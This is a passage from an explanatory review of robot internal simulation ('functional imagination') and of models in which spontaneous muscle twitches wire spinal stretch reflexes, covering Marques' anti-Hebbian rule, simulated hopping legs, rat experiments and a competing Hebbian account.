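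The mobile base and the six controllers were real progress towards a robot that could be used to test the hypothesis. ECCE1 already had two kinds of shoulder, and comparing them may have been the easiest test, but the 2013 paper reports no results from such a comparison.

### Functional imagination in other robots

Researchers elsewhere found it easier to test internal simulation on robots with wheels. Winfield, who credited Marques and Holland with the term "functional imagination", proposed using a simulator as a safety check. In his example, a robot has a wall to its left and a hole in front. It simulates four options: moving ahead to the left, straight ahead, or ahead to the right, and standing still. The simulator predicts that the first two will end in a collision or a fall, and the robot's ordinary controller chooses between the other two.

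Unlike CRONOS in the table-top experiment, this robot can act normally without its simulator, which makes the benefit of imagination much easier to measure.

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, used this design for a robot that had to get down a narrow corridor where other robots were wandering. About twice a second, the robot used its simulator to predict, for each of 18 possible destinations, how every robot in the corridor would move, including how the others would react to the walls and to one another. It heavily penalised any option that would bring another robot within 22 cm, then chose the best remaining option.

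They compared this controller with one that only reacted to obstacles, but the simulating robot had considerable advantages. A motion-capture system gave it the position of every robot, and its simulator ran the same control programs as the real robots. It would have no such programs for people in a corridor. The safety distance was deliberately longer than the range of the robots' infrared sensors, so a robot that relied on those sensors would detect another only after it had come too close. The experiment is a fair test of what a robot can do with very good predictions, but it gives much less evidence about whether a robot could make such predictions about people.

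Rockel, Konečný and colleagues (2015), in *Integrating Physics-Based Prediction with Semantic Plan Execution Monitoring*, tested functional imagination on a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, which acted as a waiter and had to carry a pepper mill on a tray. The robot simulated the drive at two speeds, 0.55 and 0.30 metres per second, and chose the slower one because the mill shook less. Without the simulations, it drove at the faster speed by default, and the mill toppled in one experiment out of four.

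This is close to the comparison that the CRONOS abstract lacked, though four experiments are very few. The apparent benefit of simulation also depends on what it is compared with, since a fixed rule to drive slowly with anything on the tray would have protected the pepper mill just as well. Simulation would be more valuable if the robot carried many different objects, some of which could safely travel faster.

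Rockel and colleagues found a good way to cope with slow simulations. Theirs ran at only about 0.4 times real time, but they ran them on other computers while the robot was still on its way to fetch the mill, so the results were ready in time for the robot to use them. This works when the robot's plan is known in advance, but it would not help with tasks that need a quick reaction, such as catching a falling cup.

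People had supplied the models for all these robots. An older robot, which Josh Bongard and colleagues described in 2006, learned a model of its own body. According to Winfield, the four-legged, starfish-like robot used internal simulation to work out its shape and how to control its body. After damage, it learned its new shape and recovered. The model did not include the robot's surroundings, so the robot could not have used it to predict whether an object on a table would fall.

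## Models of how reflexes develop from muscle twitches

In Zurich, Marques and his co-authors studied whether a nervous system could learn enough about its body from muscle twitches to wire its reflexes. These twitches, which researchers call spontaneous motor activity, occur before birth and during sleep without sensory stimulation. Each one stretches some muscles and slackens others, so a nervous system that tracked which muscles affect which sensors would learn a good deal about how its body is put together.

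In the stretch reflex, when a load stretches a muscle, signals from its sensors make that muscle contract, along with any others that pull the same way. They also inhibit the muscles that pull against it. The connections that carry these signals, called the reflex circuit, therefore have to match the layout of the muscles.

In the doctoral thesis *Spontaneous Movements during Sleep Guide Spinal Self-organization*, Petersson (2003) argued that specifying every spinal connection in the genes would take an enormous amount of genetic information, whereas a circuit that adapts could fit any individual's body. This objection doesn't apply if genes lay down general rules instead of specifying every connection. Enander, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *A model for self-organization of sensorimotor function* that recent studies describe many genetic and molecular controls on how spinal circuits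 form.

### Evidence from sleeping rats

The best biological evidence available to Marques concerned a different reflex, which pulls a body part away from something painful. Petersson, Waldenström Ellervik and colleagues (2003) studied it in young rats in *Spontaneous muscle twitches during sleep guide spinal self-organization*. Rats are born so immature that they go through stages of development after birth that humans complete in the womb, which makes those stages much easier to study in rats.

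In the method described in Petersson's thesis, a camera took about 180 images a second of a pup's tail. When the tail flicked sideways after at least 0.3 seconds of stillness, a loudspeaker sent a puff of air at the side of the tail about 40 milliseconds later. The pups had two hours of this a day. The researchers then heated each side of the tail with brief laser pulses and filmed which way it moved. The person who scored the films did not know which kind of puffs a pup had received.

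Misleading touch during twitches made the pups' withdrawal reflexes go wrong more often, according to a summary in the later paper *Sensory feedback synchronizes motor and sensory neuronal networks in the neonatal rat*. The researchers changed the feedback in living animals and the reflex changed with it, which is strong evidence that the developing spinal cord uses the sensations that follow a twitch. The result doesn't show that twitches build the reflex in the first place, and the sensations came from the skin rather than from the muscles.

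Petersson and colleagues also simulated the learning, using 597 points on the sole of a rat's hind paw. For each muscle, they compared the pattern of learned connections with the pattern of pressure changes that the muscle caused. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.94, but stayed below 0.4 when the simulated circuit learned from strong sensory input in general instead of from the touch that followed its own twitches.

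This work was a major inspiration for Marques, who extended the idea from touch to the sensors inside muscles. In their 2013 review *Twitching in Sensorimotor Development from Sleeping Rats to Robots*, Blumberg, Marques and Iida called the results from robotics "striking support" for the idea that twitches help to organise the nervous system. That is a little generous, because a model can show that twitches carry enough information to wire a reflex, but finding out whether animals use that information requires experiments on animals.

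### The learning rule

The best-known rule for learning in the nervous system is Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together. Marques used the reverse, an anti-Hebbian rule. Marques, Imtiaz and colleagues (2013), in *Self-organization of reflexive behavior from spontaneous motor activity*, wrote it as:

Q_ij = −η_ij Σ_t M_i(t) · Ṡ_j(t − D)

Q_ij is the strength of the connection between sensor j and muscle i, which excites the muscle when positive and inhibits it when negative. M_i is the command sent to the muscle, Ṡ_j is how fast the sensor's reading is changing, and D is the sensor's delay. The factor η_ij keeps the result on a standard scale by dividing the total by the sensor's fastest rate of change and by the sum of the muscle's commands.

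Suppose muscle A receives a command of 2 for ten time steps. It shortens steadily, so the scaled reading from its length sensor changes by −1 at each step. The sum is 10 × 2 × (−1) = −20. Dividing by the total command, 20, gives −1, and the rule's leading minus sign turns this into +1, so A's length sensor excites A. The opposing muscle, B, lengthens during the same twitch, so the same calculation gives −1, and B's length sensor inhibits A.

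These are the connections that the stretch reflex needs. If a load later stretches A, its sensor reading rises and A contracts against the load. When B twitches, the rule also forms an inhibitory connection from A's sensor to B, so that B does not pull against A. Without the minus sign, a stretched muscle would relax while its opponent pulled harder, and the limb would move further in the direction of the load.

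The rule also produces a third reflex, the reverse myotatic reflex. A muscle's tension rises when it twitches, so its force sensor comes to inhibit the muscle. This may protect muscles from excessive force.

In 2014, Marques and colleagues used a normalised version called the anti-Oja rule, which updates the connections continuously and stops them from growing without limit. A stable rule of this kind has the form:

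Δw = −η m (s + m w)

Here w is the strength of the connection, m the muscle's activity, s the sensor's activity and η the learning rate. The connection doesn't change while the muscle is inactive, because m is zero. During a steady twitch, it moves towards −s/m, which is positive if the muscle's own sensor gives a negative reading and negative if the opposing muscle's sensor gives a positive one. Each step covers a fraction ηm² of the remaining distance. This would explain why the researchers found that the connections settled slowly at a low learning rate and oscillated at a much higher one.

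### Two simulated legs

In their 2013 study, Marques and colleagues simulated two human legs in CALIPER, the ECCEROBOT project's simulator, instead of using a physical robot. Each leg had one pair of opposed muscles at the hip, and each muscle had a length sensor and a force sensor. The program picked a muscle at random, contracted it for one second and then waited 20 seconds for the leg to come to rest.

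Any of the eight sensors could have driven any of the four muscles, which makes 32 possible connections. Only 12 reached a significant strength, and they were the ones that the three reflexes require. The rule made no significant connections between the legs, which had no mechanical link. When the researchers added a second muscle alongside each original, 60 twitches reduced 128 possible connections to 40, and stretching one muscle also activated its partner.

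The rule also worked with sensor delays of up to 0.9 seconds. It failed at 1 second, the length of the twitch, because it works only when the command and the sensation overlap. Real twitches are brief, so they would leave less room for delay.

Disturbances were a more serious problem. The researchers gave the legs small random tugs during learning, and the correct circuits failed to appear once the chance of a tug at each time step exceeded 0.1. At 0.2, the rule connected sensors in the right leg to muscles in the left. Marques and colleagues suggested that the womb helps reflexes develop by protecting the fetus from such disturbances. But rat pups do some of this learning after birth, among their littermates, so a real spinal cord can presumably learn despite a fair amount of jostling. Petersson's simulation of touch did better, still learning when the noise was many times stronger than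 the sensations from twitches.

In the last experiment, they replaced the biological muscles with a model of ECCEROBOT's motors and elastic cords. A relaxed biological muscle stretches easily, but these motors could not turn backwards when pulled. Contracting one artificial muscle therefore raised the tension in its opponent, and the rule added inhibitory connections that the biological version lacked. This is good evidence that the circuits depend on the particular body that twitches.

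### A leg that learns to hop

In *Self-Organization of Spinal Reflexes Involving Homonymous, Antagonist and Synergistic Interactions*, Marques, Völk and colleagues moved from opposed pairs of muscles to a simulated leg with six muscles. In 2014, Marques and colleagues tried to make a leg of this kind hop by adjusting the strength of its learned reflexes.

The leg had a pelvis, a thigh and a shin, with hinges at the hip and knee. The pelvis could move only up and down. Two of the six muscles crossed both joints. Each muscle had one sensor for how fast its length was changing and another for how far its length was from a reference value. The 72 possible connections between the 12 sensors and six muscles were all set to zero at the start.

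The muscles then twitched one after another, ten times each. The researchers switched off gravity because a fetus floats and a sleeping animal usually lies down. The connections had mostly settled after each muscle had twitched once. Each sensor excited its own muscle and those that pulled the same way, and inhibited those that pulled the opposite way. Connections between muscles at different joints were very weak because a twitch at the hip barely disturbed the knee.

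In the second stage, the researchers dropped the leg from a height and tuned two reflex gains by hand. One gain scaled the strength of all 36 connections in the speed sensors' reflex network, and the other did the same for the 36 connections from the length sensors. With suitable gains, the leg hopped stably, and it kept hopping when the researchers raised and lowered the ground.

The sequence of muscle contractions came from reflexes and was not programmed. On landing, the leg folded and stretched the muscles that straighten it, which contracted by reflex and pushed the leg back up. In the air, the leg straightened too far and stretched the muscles that bend it, which pulled it back into position for the next landing. Near the stable values, raising the gain for length made the hops higher, while raising the gain for speed made them lower.

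To check that the learned connections mattered, Marques and colleagues tried more than thirty random circuits and found no gains that produced even one hop. This comparison is weak because most random circuits would connect muscles in ways that make no mechanical sense, and a person searching by hand may miss gains that work.

The tests with altered legs are more convincing. After the researchers removed the two muscles that crossed both joints, or changed where one muscle attached, the leg could still hop stably following a new round of twitches. They then moved a muscle from the back of the thigh to the same path as one at the front. Twitching reversed the sign of nearly all that muscle's connections, and moving it back restored them. When the altered leg used the circuits that had worked in the original one, it did nothing that resembled hopping.

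Even with relearned circuits, this leg could not hop stably with two gains. It now had three muscles bending the hip and only one straightening it, and a similar imbalance at the knee. The researchers solved the problem with four gains, one pair for when the foot was on the ground and another for when it was in the air. A second leg with a misplaced muscle also needed four. The original leg needed four too when its muscles had biologically realistic springiness and damping, although two were nearly enough. The finding that two gains can control 72 connections therefore depends partly on simplified muscles.

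### What the model leaves out

Unlike CRONOS with SIMNOS, the simulated leg learned from its own movement and needed no separate model of its body. The learned connections contain some of the information in a forward model, because they reflect how each muscle affects each sensor. The leg used them to react to what was happening but could not use them to try out a hop in advance.

People still wrote the learning rule, chose the posture that set the reference lengths and tuned the gains. Marques and colleagues compared the tuning to adjusting an ordinary engineering controller and called it relatively simple. They accepted that a robot would need to learn its own gains and planned to automate this. However, the tuning may not stay simple as the body grows. When they added an upper body, one pair of gains could make the leg hop and balance at the same time, but not in a stable pattern.

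Marques and colleagues deliberately left out central pattern generators, circuits in the nervous system that can produce a rhythm without sensory input, to show that reflexes can coordinate muscles by themselves. They did not deny that animals use both. Hopping suited this purpose because the ground supplies the rhythm. They wrote that the model would need something like a pattern generator to produce walking and running, which require repeated changes of posture.

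The model has more difficulty explaining why mammals can still make coordinated movements after losing sensation from their limbs. The simulated leg would stop moving, because its muscles act only when its sensors respond. Marques and colleagues replied by drawing a comparison with the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. This reflex works in the dark and in people who have become blind, but they cited evidence that people blind from birth do not develop it. They suggested that sensation might likewise be necessary for learning to coordinate the limbs but not afterwards. This is a reasonable reply, but it shows only that the objection doesn't refute the model. They acknowledged that their model had no mechanism by which a movement could become independent of sensation.

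Marques and his colleagues originally thought that twitches might form the reflex circuits from nothing. They changed their minds because of the timing of development. In chick embryos, muscles start to contract by about the seventh day and coordinated patterns appear by the ninth, which leaves very little time for experience to build the circuits. They came to favour the view that early activity sets up rough networks and later twitches tune them to the body. The 2013 paper cites an observation that fits this view. At birth, a muscle's stretch sensors excite both that muscle and the opposing one, and the connections to the opposing muscle later disappear. A genetic timetable could also remove these connections, so the observation doesn't settle the matter.

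The model also simplified twitching by contracting one muscle at a time, whereas Blumberg (2013) found that twitches in infant rats have structure within and between limbs from birth. Marques and colleagues replied that a single muscle dominates many twitches during sleep. They expected their rule to work when muscles sometimes twitched together by chance, but warned that muscles that always twitched together could acquire the wrong connections. They did not establish how much coordination the rule could tolerate.

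### A different rule

Enander and colleagues agree that twitches could wire a stretch reflex, but they object to reversed Hebbian learning because it does not fit what biologists know about learning in the spinal cord. However, ordinary Hebbian learning seems to produce the wrong wiring, because it strengthens connections between cells that are active at the same time, and a muscle's stretch sensor goes quiet when the muscle contracts and shortens.

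Their solution relies on beta motoneurons, a type of motor neuron that activates both the main muscle and the small muscle fibres inside its stretch sensors. Before birth, the main muscle is weak, so a command from a beta motoneuron can tighten the sensor more than the muscle's shortening slackens it. The sensor therefore fires at the same time as the motor neuron, and ordinary Hebbian learning connects them.

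They tested this on an invented creature with two limbs and four muscles, which could move only along a line. With muscles at 10% of full strength, random twitches produced the normal connections between sensors and their own muscles, but only when the model included beta motoneurons. Stronger, more coordinated activity made the connections less selective.

This model has a more plausible learning rule than Marques's. Marques and colleagues admitted in 2013 that their rule could turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one, which real connections cannot do. But their rule explains more, because it also produces the inhibition of opposing muscles, whereas this model covers only the direct excitatory connections from stretch sensors to motor neurons. Together, the two models are a good argument that twitches carry useful information about the body, but how the spinal cord would extract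 it remains uncertain.

### Twitching after infancy

Marques and colleagues also proposed that twitches keep reflexes matched to the body throughout life, for example after growth or injury. In a 2026 review, *REM-sleep twitching in adults and the maintenance of specialized sensorimotor systems*, Blumberg, Myroth and colleagues similarly suggest that adult twitching, which researchers long dismissed as a by-product of dreams, maintains and recalibrates the systems that control movement. Such twitching might even help people recover after a stroke or an amputation.

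Their evidence is preliminary. They collected videos of sleeping animals from published studies, colleagues, YouTube and Reddit, and noticed that adults seem to twitch most in the body parts they use to explore the world, such as rats' whiskers, raccoons' hands and elephants' trunks. For many species they had only one or two short clips, and they acknowledge that people who film sleeping animals may focus on the face.

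In rats, limb twitching declines between 12 and 24 days of age while whisker twitching increases. This pattern, if it is real, is a difficulty for a theory about how leg reflexes develop. The simulated leg needed only about one twitch per muscle, so occasional twitches might be enough to maintain a reflex, but there is no reason to expect a real spinal cord to learn that fast.

The brain's response to twitches also changes with age. *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development* reports that 74% of motor cortex neurons were active during twitches in 12-day-old rats, but only 24% in 24-day-old rats. Some response therefore continues after infancy, though this is little evidence about the spinal circuits that Marques modelled.

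*Do twitching and twitch-spindle coupling differ between N2 and N3 sleep* notes that between three and six months of age, human infants increasingly twitch outside REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming. This may be a problem for the 2014 model, which assumes that reflexes don't interfere with the movements that train them. Marques and colleagues justified this assumption by pointing out that the nervous system seems to inhibit spinal reflexes during REM sleep. Reflexes may interfere more with twitches at other times.

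Marques and colleagues proposed two experiments on animals. One would impair the muscle sensors early in development to examine the reflexes that form. The other would alter an animal's muscles or skeleton to test whether its reflexes change to match. Running the second experiment in adults could also help distinguish between the two learning rules. Under Marques's rule, twitches would rewire the stretch reflex at any age, while the mechanism that Enander and colleagues describe works best when muscles are still weak.
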